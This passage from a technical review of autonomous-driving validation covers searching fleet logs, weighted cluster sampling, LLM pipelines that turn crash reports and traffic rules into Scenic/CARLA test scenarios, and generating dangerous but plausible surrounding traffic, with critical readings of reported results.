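The Argoverse competition also reports balanced accuracy for whole logs, which is the average of the share of matching logs that the search finds and the share of non-matching logs that it rejects. The best result in 2026 was 80.75%. If a search had that accuracy on both matching and non-matching clips in the store of 100,000, it would miss about a fifth of the events and return some 19,000 false hits. If it had the same balanced accuracy but returned no false hits, it would miss 38% of the events. Neither search would be reliable enough to show that a store contains no further examples of a dangerous situation.

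NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, another 2026 competition, uses a stricter measure. If 20 clips match a request, the score is the share of those 20 that appear in the first 20 results. The test set has only a little over 600 videos, so even this measure gives a limited idea of how well a method would search a fleet's logs.

### Grouping scenes by their vectors

Searching by request finds only the kinds of events the tester thought to ask for. Grouping by vectors needs no request and can also reduce the number of simulations. Farid and colleagues at the robotaxi developer Zoox gave an early account of this approach in *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024). They estimate that using ordinary simulation to confirm that a violation occurs less than once in 50,000 miles would cost roughly $93,000 in computing for each software change. Their stated assumptions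 give about $23,000 per operating area, so the total is consistent with four areas.

Their model learns from 14 million recorded 10-second snippets, which contain the states of vehicles, traffic signals and road features but no camera images. The developers hide parts of each snippet and train the model to reconstruct them. To do this well, it has to learn how traffic usually behaves. It then represents each scene as a vector of 64 numbers, and scenes with similar driving tend to have similar vectors.

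To score difficulty, Farid and colleagues then froze the model and trained a small classifier on top of it with 80,000 other snippets. Half of these had led to a collision when the ADS drove them again in simulation. The classifier gives each new scene a score between 0 and 1. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) had already found that collision rates rise clearly with a difficulty score.

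A clustering program then groups the scenes by their vectors and difficulty scores together. Each cluster *j* receives a weight

*w*ⱼ = *K* + mean difficulty of the scenes in cluster *j*

The sampler picks a cluster with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a random scene from it that has not yet been run. With *K* = 1, the hardest cluster is at most twice as likely to be picked as the easiest, and a very large *K* makes all clusters equally likely. The size of a cluster does not affect its weight, so a cluster of 40,000 quiet motorway scenes gets no more runs than a cluster of 500 awkward left turns with the same average difficulty.

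This sample contains too many hard and unusual scenes, so its raw collision rate is too high. To correct it, the tester divides the number of collisions found in each cluster by the fraction of the cluster's scenes that were run. Suppose the tester ran 400 of the 40,000 motorway scenes and found one collision, then ran 250 of the 500 left turns and found ten. The estimate is 1 / 0.01 + 10 / 0.5 = 120 collisions in 40,500 scenes, or 0.3%, whereas the raw rate is 11 in 650, or 1.7%. The corrected estimate can depend heavily on a single collision. Here, the one motorway collision contributes 100 of the 120, and without it the estimate would fall to 20.

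Farid and colleagues tested the method on 800,000 scenes held out from the difficulty model's training. Simulating all of them produced 1,300 collisions, so a random tenth of the scenes should produce about 130. Picking the most difficult scenes first found collisions fastest but missed 8% of the clusters, while the weighted sample covered every cluster. The paper shows the reduction in runs compared with random sampling only as a curve, so another developer cannot tell how many fewer runs they would need.

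The difficulty score also depends on the simulator and on the version of the ADS that produced the training collisions. A new version may fail in scenes that the old one handled easily. Farid and colleagues suggest retraining the score on recent runs. The weighting also limits the effect of an outdated score, because even clusters with low scores get some runs.

Another problem is that vectors made from video may group clips more by appearance, such as wet streets at night, than by what the vehicles do. *TraVEL* (2026) adapts a general video model so that its vectors depend more on the recording car's motion. It still stores only one vector per clip, which keeps searches fast.

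### Events that no log contains

Both methods can only find situations that the fleet has already recorded. The 800,000 scenes in the Zoox test cover about 50,000 miles. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 0.1 crashes on average over that distance. Simulation can turn a harmless recording into a collision by having new software drive the car in the recorded scene, but the road and the initial traffic still come from the recording.

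The search also depends on what the perception system recorded. If the tracker misses a cyclist in the dark, RefProg has no track to find, even though that scene might expose a weakness in the ADS. Davidson and colleagues had to reject a request for an oncoming ambulance because Argoverse 2 has no ambulance class.

They also left out objects more than 50 m away because current perception models struggle at long range. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 50 m in 1.7 seconds. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at that distance, it would have to brake at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit of its tyres on a dry road.

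## Turning crash reports and traffic rules into runnable scenarios

Test fleets record few serious crashes, but investigators have described thousands. CIREN, a crash database of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, holds 2,538 detailed cases. Driver's handbooks describe how a car should behave in situations that a fleet may never have met. A simulator cannot run either kind of text, and converting one by hand is slow. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 260 lines of scenario code for a single cut-in.

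Language models can now do much of the work of converting crash reports and traffic rules into runnable scenarios. Most systems follow a similar procedure. They extract the facts from the text, enter them in a structured form, find a matching road on the simulator's map, write the scenario script, check it, run it and repair what fails.

### One crash from report to simulator

The crash in CIREN case 128697 happened on a dry two-lane road in cloudy daylight. A Volkswagen Beetle was heading west when an eastbound Chevrolet Monte Carlo drifted across the centre line, its driver reportedly asleep. The Beetle's driver could not avoid it, and the cars collided head-on. The case file contains a written summary and a sketch.

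Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, use this case to illustrate their method. Their pipeline turns such files into tests of Autoware, an open-source ADS, in the simulator CARLA. "DSL" stands for domain-specific language, which here means a form with fixed fields and lists of permitted entries. The pipeline gives GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the summary, the sketch, the relevant traffic rules, the definition of the form and a worked example. A follow-up prompt asks the model to compare its entries with the report and correct any that disagree. For this crash, a completed form would contain roughly the following:

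| Part of the form | Entry | Basis in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Cloudy, daytime | Summary |
| Road network | Straight, two-way, two lanes | Summary and sketch |
| ADS vehicle | Car, going forward | The Beetle |
| Other vehicle | Car, from the opposite direction, crossing the centre line | The Monte Carlo |
| Pass-fail condition | Stay on the correct side of the road | California traffic law |
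| Speeds | No entry | The summary gives none |

The tester also has to decide which car the ADS will drive. In this table, the ADS takes the place of the Beetle. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows the same principle, giving the ADS the vehicle that contributes least to the crash. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) builds a separate test for each vehicle involved. In this crash, an ADS in the Monte Carlo would have an easy test, since it cannot fall asleep and would only have to stay in its lane.

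The scenario then needs a road on a simulator map. The pipeline of Safa and colleagues uses a short list of rules that assigns every straight two-lane road to CARLA's Town02 map and every junction to Town05. TARGET instead lists the routes on a map, keeps those with the required signs, markings and junctions, and searches nearby for a route that the other vehicle could take. If it finds no suitable route, it reports that the map cannot host the scenario.

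SoVAR also recalculates the paths, because a left turn that works on one road can end in the oncoming lanes of a road twice as wide. A constraint solver looks for paths that fit the new road and bring both cars to the same place at the same time. Each car keeps a constant speed, so in the simplest case

*d*₁ / *v*₁ = *d*₂ / *v*₂

where *d* is a car's distance from the collision point and *v* is its speed. If the Beetle starts 40 m away at 10 m/s, the Monte Carlo has to start 48 m away at 12 m/s.

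A program then fills in a script template. A simplified script for this crash, written in the scenario language Scenic, might look like this:

```
param map = localPath('Town02.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town02'
param weather = 'CloudyNoon'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

param OTHER_SPEED = VerifaiRange(8, 12)

behavior DriftLeft():
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=globalParameters.OTHER_SPEED) for 1 seconds
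    while True:
        take SetSteerAction(-0.03)

ego = new Car with blueprint 'vehicle.lincoln.mkz_2017'
other = new Car offset by (-3.5, 70), facing roadDirection,
    with behavior DriftLeft()
```

The map, the weather, the speed range and the model of the ADS vehicle ("ego") follow the pipeline's settings, while the starting gap of 70 m and the details of the drift are illustrative. With `VerifaiRange(8, 12)`, Scenic chooses a new speed between 8 and 12 m/s for each run. One report can therefore produce many tests, and Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 variations of each scenario.

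Before the run, the Scenic compiler rejects misspelt commands and references to objects that do not exist. Scenic also discards starting positions in which two cars overlap. The simulator then runs the script with the ADS controlling its car, and a monitor checks the drive against the pass-fail condition.

ScenicNL, an earlier system that writes Scenic programs from police reports, sends compiler errors back to the language model for repair. LeGEND checks the model's output earlier, when the model summarizes the crash. If the summary has the wrong format, for example if an interaction doesn't involve exactly two vehicles, the model has to try again. Safa and colleagues' pipeline leaves less code to repair because the model only fills in the form and the template supplies the code.

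### Four systems and their results

Apollo, which appears twice in this table, is the open-source ADS of the Chinese company Baidu.

| System | Input | Language model | Simulator and ADS | Extraction accuracy | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET, 2023 version | 98 rules from the Texas Driver Handbook | GPT-4 | CARLA; Autoware and three research systems | 90 of 98 rules entirely correct | About 700 rule violations, collisions and other problems in 217 scenarios |
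| SoVAR | Crash reports from an NHTSA survey | GPT-4 | LGSVL; Apollo 6.0 | 76% to 100%, depending on the fact, in 150 reports | 25 collisions from 200 reports |
| LeGEND | 20 crash reports from the same survey | GPT-4 | LGSVL; Apollo 7.0 | No percentage; ten students rated five cases | 96 collisions of 11 types in 1,400 runs |
| Extended Scenic pipeline | CIREN summaries with sketches | GPT-4o mini | CARLA; Autoware | 97% to 100%, depending on the part of the form, in 50 cases | The expected rule violations in six scenarios |

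Safa and colleagues measured extraction by comparing the model's forms with references written by people. The model scored 100% on the environment and the road network, 98% on the pass-fail condition and 97% on the actors (the vehicles and what they do).

These scores would be lower if they counted whole scenarios. The 97% figure must count individual entries, since 97% of 50 is not a whole number. The form has five entries for each vehicle, covering its type, behaviour and position. If each entry had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten entries for a two-car crash would be right in only 0.97¹⁰ = 74% of cases. The true share may be higher because errors probably cluster in difficult reports, but one wrong entry about a vehicle can turn the scenario into a different event. Similarly, TARGET's complete system scored at least 98% on every field of its form but got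 only 90 of the 98 rules, or 92%, entirely right.

In SoVAR's evaluation, GPT-4 identified the speed limit and the number of participants correctly in all 150 reports, but it got the vehicles' actions right in only 76% of cases and their starting lanes in 77%. Many of its mistakes involved actions that the report only implied. For example, a report might say that a car crossed the double yellow line without adding that it was then driving on the wrong side of the road. The report on crash 128697 uses similar wording. Guo and colleagues raised accuracy on actions from 55% to 76% by explaining each field in the prompt and adding rules, such as not to record a turn that the driver intended but never made. AC3R, an older tool that uses conventional language processing, got 44% of actions right.

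All four systems used models from 2023 or 2024, and newer models would probably do better. In the TARGET experiments, GPT-3.5 parsed only about 30 of the 98 rules without error, while GPT-4 parsed 71 even without the added checks.

### Writing code directly or filling in a form

A form prevents some model errors but also restricts what the tester can describe. TARGET generated its scripts from a template, and 90% of them ran normally. Most of the rest failed because of apparent bugs in CARLA, which placed some vehicles under the ground. The scripts covered only 54 of the 98 rules because CARLA could not represent the other 44, even after the researchers added traffic signs and railway tracks to its maps.

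A model that writes the code itself can describe things that the designers of a form did not foresee. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, tried to make this more reliable with retrieval and a fixed order of work. Their system first divides the request into the road layout, the ADS vehicle, the other objects and the conditions for starting and ending the run, then writes the code for one component at a time. For each component, it retrieves the three most similar pieces of existing Scenic code, and it also gives the model the code written so far so that the parts fit together.

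The researchers tested Chat2Scenic on 123 descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, NHTSA documents and a CARLA driving competition. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 94 of the 123 scripts ran, or 76.42%. A human check of the running scripts gave an average accuracy of 76.12%. Multiplying the two gives the overall score:

0.7642 × 0.7612 = 58.17%

The same model was also tested in two other systems. ChatScene, which assembles scripts from stored pieces of code, produced a running script for 30% of the descriptions. NL2Scenic, which writes the whole script at once, did so for 16%. Multiplying each rate by the system's accuracy gives both a score of about 11%.

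Without retrieval, Chat2Scenic's prompting aids, which included syntax notes, worked examples and step-by-step instructions, got 54% of the scripts to run. Adding retrieved code raised this to 76%, but also retrieving passages from the documentation lowered it to 57%. The researchers suggest that the documentation explains concepts better than it guides code writing. Giving the model every available reference can therefore make its scripts less likely to run.

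The choice of model mattered even more. None of the five open models, with 20 to 30 billion weights each, produced more than two scripts that ran out of 123. This is a problem for companies that want to convert confidential incident files on their own computers, though it matters less for public crash reports.

Chat2Scenic lets a user correct the model's interpretation of a request in a chat before the model writes the code. It does not yet send simulator errors back to the model so that the model can repair its scripts automatically, but Gao, Miao and colleagues plan to add this.

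### One prompt or several stages

Crash reports are long and include details a simulator does not need, such as the drivers' injuries and where the cars came to rest. LeGEND therefore processes them in two stages. The first prompt reduces the report to a short list of what each vehicle did and how the vehicles interacted, using a small set of verbs such as "brake" and "swerve left". The second converts this list into a logical scenario, with a range for each parameter.

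To test whether the intermediate list helps, Tang and colleagues built a version that goes from the report to the logical scenario in a single prompt. Both versions used the same reports and a budget of 1,400 simulations. The single-prompt version found 28 collisions of two types, while the full system found 96 collisions of 11 types. The researchers then examined nine cases in which only the full system had exposed a distinct type of collision. In seven of them, the single-prompt version had left out manoeuvres, put them in the wrong order or chosen unsuitable ranges. This is the best evidence from any of these systems that a more faithful conversion exposes more failures in the ADS.

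Some extra stages help much more than others. TARGET uses one prompt to extract the facts, one to have the model check its own work and one to match its wording to the permitted entries. The self-check raised the number of fully correct rules only from 71 to 73, while matching the wording raised it to 90. Many of the errors were differences in vocabulary, such as "go straight" where the permitted entry was "go forward". The small gain from the self-check suggests that testers should not rely on a model to find its own misreadings.

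### Fixing the values or searching over them

A crash report describes one event, and a small change in speed or timing may decide whether an ADS handles it safely. TARGET mostly uses a single value for each setting. For example, it sets CARLA's fog density to 0.5 whenever a rule mentions fog. Safa and colleagues draw values at random from narrow ranges, which shows how much the outcome varies but does not direct the tests towards dangerous scenarios.

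In LeGEND, the language model determines the kind of event, and a genetic algorithm then searches for the values that make it most dangerous. The algorithm favours runs in which another vehicle comes close to the ADS or the ADS often has to change its acceleration. It also favours combinations of values that differ from those already tried.

Tang and colleagues compared LeGEND with AV-Fuzzer, an older search tool that starts from random traffic. AV-Fuzzer found 297 collisions, about three times as many as LeGEND, but they were of only four types, all of which LeGEND also found. LeGEND was still finding new types after more than 1,300 of its 1,400 simulations, so more simulations might have revealed others.

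This comparison favours LeGEND in two ways. The researchers ran AV-Fuzzer on a fixed road with a constant number of other vehicles, because it can do little to vary either. They also classified collisions by what the vehicles did beforehand, so LeGEND, which starts from 20 different crash reports, is likely to produce more types. Eleven types of collision do not necessarily mean 11 different defects in Apollo.

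### How conversions go wrong

Survey respondents complained about generated scenarios that contradict themselves or break the laws of physics. These faults are easier to spot than a plausible script that does not match its source.

Students who reviewed LeGEND's output found that GPT-4 sometimes made up an action for a vehicle when the report did not say exactly what the vehicle did. A restricted list of verbs does not prevent this, since the model can pick a permitted verb that has no basis in the report. The surest check is for a person to compare each entry with the report, which is faster if the system stores the relevant sentence with the entry.

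Reports also omit facts that a simulator needs, so the software has to fill them in. The summary of crash 128697 gives no speeds, and the pipeline's default is 10 m/s. Two oncoming cars 100 m apart would meet after five seconds at that speed, but after only two seconds at 25 m/s each. The Beetle's driver was taken to a trauma centre by helicopter, so the real speeds may well have been higher than the default.

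If the other car's direction is missing, the same pipeline assumes it is oncoming, because that is the riskiest arrangement. An incomplete report of a rear-end crash could become a head-on test. SoVAR also uses default values, on the assumption that details missing from a report were not crucial to the crash. But an investigator may leave out a speed because nobody knew it. The system should mark every default in the finished script so that testers can vary it and see whether the verdict changes.

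Ranges chosen by a language model can be faulty too. Tang and colleagues give the example of two cars in the same lane, one starting between 0 and 5 m along the road and the other between 5 and 10 m. If they start at 4 m and 6 m, the cars overlap before the test begins. LeGEND uses the model's range only if it passes a set of rules and is narrower than the default.

A script may also run without error but show a different event from the one described. In the Scenic example above, two cars travelling at 10 m/s would meet after about three and a half seconds. If the drift began after three seconds instead of one, the cars would pass each other. If an ADS took the Beetle's place, a tester might then wrongly credit it with avoiding a crash.

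Before the ADS takes over a car, SoVAR usefully checks each scenario by moving all the vehicles along their planned paths in the simulator and seeing whether the reported type of crash occurs. Guo and colleagues did this for 150 reports on three different roads each, and 372 of the 450 attempts (about 83%) reproduced the crash. In 63 attempts the cars collided in the wrong way or not at all, in nine a car illegally crossed a line, and in six the software could not plan the paths. T-junctions were the hardest, with a success rate of 73%. The researchers appear to have assumed that the model had read the vehicles' actions correctly when they judged the paths, so the success rate for the whole process from report to simulation would be lower.

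When there is no crash to replay, people have to check a scenario by watching it. Deng, Yao and colleagues showed students 75 of TARGET's scenarios with the traffic rules behind them. Every student saw at least a partial match in 50 of these, and 23 matched completely. Some mismatches came from the simulator, not the language model. On some maps, for example, wet roads looked more like shadows, and CARLA's data listed most broken lines as solid. In Chat2Scenic's scripts that ran, the road scored 91% for accuracy but the moving objects only 58%, so reviewers should concentrate on what the vehicles do.

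Legal wording causes a different problem, because it is sometimes too vague to give a precise pass-fail condition. Section 22349 of the California Vehicle Code sets a general maximum of 65 mph, which a program can check at every time step. But Section 22350 forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent", which can't be expressed as a single number.

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, use a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can also express time limits. A stop-sign rule might become

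G (near → (¬crossed U₍₀,₃₀₎ stopped))

This means that whenever the car is near the stop line, it must stop within 30 seconds and must not cross the line before then. The law requires the stop, but the 30-second limit and the distance that counts as "near" are the tester's choices. A formula can therefore be valid logic and still misstate the rule. Manas and colleagues intend a person to supervise the translation. Testers can also try each formula on drives that experts have already judged, including borderline ones, and look for disagreements.

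### Accurate extraction and useful tests

An accurate form may not produce a useful test, and some errors in a form have no effect on the test. SoVAR sent Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects instead of simulated sensor data and did not simulate the effects of weather, so the model's 77% accuracy on weather did not affect the collisions SoVAR found. That accuracy would matter in a test of an end-to-end system that has to detect objects in the rain.

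Guo and colleagues provide evidence that crash reports help to find failures. Their SoVAR scenarios produced 25 collisions, compared with four when they gave Apollo the same trips but generated the other vehicles' paths at random. However, the SoVAR scenarios are designed to bring another vehicle to the same place as Apollo at the same time, which random paths seldom do. A tougher comparison would have used random manoeuvres with the same timing. The result shows that creating a conflict between vehicles is useful, but it does not show how much the reports or the language model contributed.

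Some of the collisions reveal faults in Apollo, which failed to give way when turning and braked too late for cars pulling out of parking spaces. Others began when another vehicle made an illegal move, such as turning left from the right-hand lane. Guo and colleagues do not blame Apollo for those crashes, but they argue that an ADS should take evasive action when there is time.

TARGET's total of about 700 problems is an even poorer guide to the number of defects, because the researchers traced many of the problems to a few causes. Autoware had trouble detecting stationary or slow vehicles, and another system, MMFN, sometimes mistook the roadside for a junction. A third system, LAV, had only two collisions and the fewest rule violations, but in 70 runs it failed to reach its destination in time because it often stopped at empty junctions. Without TARGET's time limit, LAV would have looked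 like the safest of the four systems.

A conference summary of *TARGET* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger evaluation with 284 scenarios, three simulators and seven driving systems, including Apollo. The evaluation found 610 violations, collisions and timeouts, and developers confirmed two as genuine issues. The other 608 are not necessarily false alarms, but a count of bad runs can far exceed the number of confirmed defects.

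The Extended Scenic pipeline has high extraction scores, but its evaluation gives little evidence that it finds faults. Safa and colleagues compared the expected number of rule violations in six scenarios with the counts of two human assessors. One assessor's count matched in all six scenarios and the other's in four. This shows that the scripts reproduce the intended events, but not that Autoware was to blame for them. In the T-junction scenario, for instance, the script recreated a brake failure that forced a vehicle into the junction. The researchers say that the tests also exposed unexpected failures in Autoware, but they do not report how many.

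Chat2Scenic evaluates only whether its scripts run and match their descriptions, and does not report any failures in an ADS. None of these teams has compared the failures found by its generated scripts with those found by scripts that engineers wrote from the same reports. Such a comparison would show whether the generated scripts, which take less time to write, miss failures that the engineers' scripts find.

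## Making surrounding traffic dangerous but plausible

Testers can build a script from a crash report to reproduce the crash. They can also take a recording of uneventful driving and change another vehicle's path so that it endangers the tested car. Researchers call the altered vehicle the adversary or opponent.

A surrounding vehicle with no limits on how it drives can cause a crash with almost any car. For example, a lorry that swerves across the central reservation will hit most oncoming traffic, but testers learn little from the collision about the software in the car it hits. Surrounding vehicles therefore have to be dangerous while still driving roughly as people do.

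### Risk and plausibility in one objective

The task can be written as an optimisation problem:

maximise *R*(τ, π) subject to *p*(τ | *s*) ≥ *c*

Here *s* is the starting scene, including the map and everyone's recent movements, τ is the future paths of the other road users, and π is the planner or ADS under test. *R* measures risk, for example by how close the cars come to each other. *p* is the probability that real drivers would follow those paths, and *c* is the lowest value of *p* the tester accepts. Lowering *c* produces more crashes but less plausible traffic.

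*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) gives a general formula that contains only the risk. It chooses the generator's settings θ to minimise the expected performance *Q* of the tested policy:

θ̂ = arg min E[*Q*(*x*, π)], with scenarios *x* drawn from *p*_θ(*x*)

Such a generator tends to produce near-copies, as search-based methods do, so the survey suggests adding a constraint or a reward for variety.

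Each system approximates *p* because nobody can calculate it exactly. Some draw paths from a model trained on recorded traffic, which mostly produces paths like those in the recordings. Others reject any path that leaves the road or exceeds an acceleration limit, or subtract a penalty from its score. A penalty is weaker than a rejection because a large enough gain in risk can outweigh it.

### Dividing the work between two models

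In most recent systems, a language model decides which vehicle will cause trouble and how, and a separate program or trajectory model works out the motion. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seeking to Collide* that this is because language models learn from text and handle numerical paths poorly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AnchorDrive*. They tested LLMscenario, an older method in which the language model rewrites the vehicles' paths itself. The tested car or the opponent left the road in 14% of LLMscenario's scenarios, compared with 2% for AnchorDrive, which has a diffusion model redraw the paths.

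*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a Mistral language model with 7 billion weights on 1,500 examples of collision reasoning. For each scene, the model outputs a collision type, one main opponent, up to two supporting vehicles, and the place and time of the conflict. A trajectory predictor generates 32 candidate paths for the opponent, and a ranking program selects the most dangerous one that passes a set of checks. The supporting vehicles may block the tested car's escape but must not touch the car, so that every crash has one clear cause.

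Mei and colleagues' language model picks the most dangerous behaviour for the opponent vehicle from a library, such as an aggressive cut-in. A short program, also written by a language model, calculates where the opponent should end up, and another draws a smooth path to that point. The system stores each program under the behaviour's name and reuses it, which saves time during a test. If no stored behaviour fits, the language model can add one. In a scene where both cars were turning left, it added a high-speed merge from the blind side. LLM-Attacker, an earlier system from the same group, also uses language models to choose the opponent.

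*TrafficAlign* (Tu, Niu and Zhang, 2026) leaves more of the scenario to the language model, which writes a full description in words. A program then converts the description into a Scenic script for CARLA. To make the descriptions typical of a particular place, the researchers collected 261 YouTube driving videos from six regions, including Los Angeles, Yellowstone and Switzerland. GPT-4.1 nano described one frame from every 15 seconds of video, and GPT-5 translated the descriptions into a formal notation so that a program could find missing details. The researchers used the checked descriptions to fine-tune a small Llama model with 3 billion weights. For each new scenario, a search tries 50 variations and keeps the two hardest for a simple driving model.

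### Steering a diffusion model towards a crash

Left to itself, a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic produces few crashes. Guidance changes this by correcting the paths at every denoising step. Jiang and colleagues use the formula

τ̃₀ = τ̂₀ − α Σₖ ∇*J*(τ̂₀)

At step *k*, the network estimates the finished paths, τ̂₀, from the noisy ones. The loss *J* is low when the estimated paths do what the tester asked for. Its gradient ∇*J* shows how small changes to the noisy paths would raise the loss, so subtracting the gradient lowers it. The tester sets the strength of this correction, α, and Σₖ is the variance of the noise at that step. The network then continues denoising from the corrected paths, τ̃₀.

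Suppose *J* is the squared distance between the opponent and a point just in front of the tested car, and the opponent is 2 m from that point. If the correction acted directly on positions, the gradient would be 2 × 2 = 4. With αΣₖ = 0.1, the opponent would move 0.4 m closer. Twenty corrections alone, each calculated from the remaining distance, would leave it about 2 cm from the point. But between corrections, the network moves the path back towards ordinary driving, so the final path is a compromise between causing the requested crash and resembling the recorded traffic.

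The language model supplies *J*. In *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes *J* as program code from a request for a scenario such as a high-speed overtaking collision. If the code fails, a second prompt is used to repair it. Two fixed terms discourage vehicles from leaving the road or hitting bystanders.

Jiang and colleagues argue that complex manoeuvres are hard to express as a loss function. In AnchorDrive, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first acts out the crash by setting the accelerations of both cars for 0.4 seconds at a time. After each plan, a second prompt checks whether the requested crash is getting closer and whether the cars have broken any rules. The language model then selects up to ten anchor points for each car, such as its position at the start of a lane change and just before impact. The main part of the loss is

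*J*_anchor = Σᵢ ‖*p*(*t*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ‖²

where *p*ᵢ is an anchor and *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the car's position at the same moment. The diffusion model is free to smooth everything between the anchors. In one published example, the language model let the opponent drift slightly over the road boundary, and the regenerated path stayed inside it.

### What the collision rates measure

| System | Data | What drove the tested car | Collision rate | Highest rate among other methods | Realism measure |
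|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorDrive | highD, 16.5 hours of motorway traffic filmed by drone | The same models that drove the opponent | 86% | LLMscenario, 83% | Speeds and accelerations compared with real traffic; vehicles leaving the road; unwanted collisions |
| KG-ASG | Waymo recordings rebuilt in the simulator MetaDrive | The recorded path | 92.6% | A rule-based attack, 100% | Speeds, accelerations and turning compared with real traffic; penalties for violations |
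| KG-ASG | The same | A policy trained by trial and error | 39.0% | The same rule-based attack, 65.6% | The same |
| TrafficAlign | Descriptions from YouTube videos, tested in CARLA | Three simple learned drivers | 85.2% to 93.3%, by region | ChatScene, 82.5% | A plot comparing the texts of real and generated scenarios |
| LD-Scene | nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore | A rule-based planner | 40.75% | AdvSim, 24.72% | Vehicles leaving the road; unwanted collisions |
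| *Seeking to Collide* | 81 Waymo scenes | Not stated | 75% | A trajectory predictor, 41% | Speeds and accelerations compared with the recordings |

These rates cannot be ranked, largely because the tested cars differ so much. AnchorDrive has no independent planner driving the tested car. In a published log, that car keeps exactly the same speed for ten frames while the opponent brakes at 3 m/s² and begins to move sideways towards it. The 86% is therefore the rate at which AnchorDrive produced a collision between two cars it controlled. To learn how often a real ADS would crash, a tester would have to put one in the tested car and rerun the scenarios, and some of the crashes would probably disappear.

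KG-ASG caused a crash in 92.6% of scenarios when the car followed its recorded path and could not brake. Against a controller that slows for the vehicle in front, the rate was 47.4%. Wang and colleagues then gave the system information about how the controller had avoided the crash and let it revise the scenario up to five times, for example by delaying the cut-in to leave less room for braking. This raised the rate to 55.4%, a gain of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±2.5 points, 500 scenarios). None of the controllers is a complete ADS, but a crash with a car that can react is much better evidence than a crash with one that replays a recording.

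TrafficAlign's tests used drivers that can react but perceive very little. They receive the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their turning rate and a signal that detects vehicles ahead, but no information about cars coming from the side. Even the least effective of the other methods made them crash in 58% of runs, so a crash rate of 93% is little evidence of how a full system such as Apollo or Autoware would cope.

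LD-Scene's planner provided a more independent test. LD-Scene's opponents left the road less often than AdvSim's (12.5% of cases versus 15.6%) but hit bystanders more often (4.9% versus 0.6%). In Mei and colleagues' 81 scenes, the average of each scene's lowest TTC fell from 1.62 to 1.08 seconds. Mei and colleagues call their method online but describe repeated interaction with the tested car as an extension.

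### What the language model adds

Researchers usually assess a component's contribution through an ablation, in which they remove the component and repeat the test. The clearest case is KG-ASG. With the same number of opponents, the collision rate was 93.0% without the language model and 92.6% with the full system, so the language model did not increase the collision rate.

Wang and colleagues instead credit the language model, along with their rules, with making the crashes easier to interpret. Without the model, several vehicles hit the tested car in 43.6% of cases, compared with none in the full system. But the full system also has a filter that forbids such crashes, which would by itself explain the zero. Before the researchers added the filter, the fully trained language model produced a valid crash with the intended opponent in 68.8% of cases, down from 84.2% after its first stage of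 training. Testing a version with the filter but no language model would have separated the two effects.

TrafficAlign has a more informative ablation, in which five unmodified language models wrote the scenarios for Los Angeles. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a collision rate of 89.4% and GPT-5 88.9%, compared with 93.3% for the much smaller fine-tuned model. If each of the three drivers ran all 80 scenarios once, the fine-tuned model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is about nine runs in 240. An off-the-shelf model therefore achieved most of the improvement over ChatScene's 82.5%. It is also unclear why descriptions of more typical traffic should cause more crashes.

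In AnchorDrive, checking the language model's plans raised the share of scenarios that matched the request from 72% to 85% and cut collisions with bystanders from 15% to 6%. Redrawing the paths with the diffusion model removed the remaining bystander collisions but lowered the share of matching scenarios to 81%. Jiang and colleagues did not try having a person or a simple program choose the anchors. LD-Scene's collision rate rose from 1.26% without guidance to 39.68% with a loss written by GPT-4o, but an engineer's loss might have worked as well.

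In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the choice of manoeuvres strongly affected the collision rate. When DeepSeek-V3 could choose only close following or emergency braking, the rate was 22%. With the full library it was 65%, and the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 75%. R1's choice of the most dangerous behaviour agreed with human labels in 81.5% of scenes. However, the analyser used only seven types of behaviour, so a program could try all seven in each of the 81 scenes and keep the most dangerous, using 567 runs. Without that comparison, the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of a varied library than for the value of a language model.

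The best-supported practical benefit is control over the kind of crash, which a tester can request in plain language. AnchorDrive produced the requested kind in 81% of cases, compared with 55% for Jiang and colleagues' reimplementation of LD-Scene.

### Could the tested car have avoided the crash?

If a car cuts in and the tested car closes on it at 10 m/s, the required deceleration is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. A 20 m gap requires 10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking. A 5 m gap requires 10² / 10 = 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

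No driver or computer brakes instantly. During a reaction time *t* at closing speed *v*, the gap *d* shrinks by *vt*, so the required deceleration *a* becomes

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − *vt*))

| Reaction time | Braking needed with a 20 m gap | Braking needed with a 5 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 0.25 s | 2.9 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | Impact as braking begins |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | Impact before braking |
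| 1.5 s | 10 m/s² | Impact before braking |

A collision in the 20 m cut-in is easy to avoid with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds but practically impossible to avoid with 1.5 seconds. A tester who doesn't state the assumed reaction time can therefore reach almost any verdict. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the smallest gap that allows the car to avoid a collision is 10 × 0.5 + 10² / 16 = 11.25 m.

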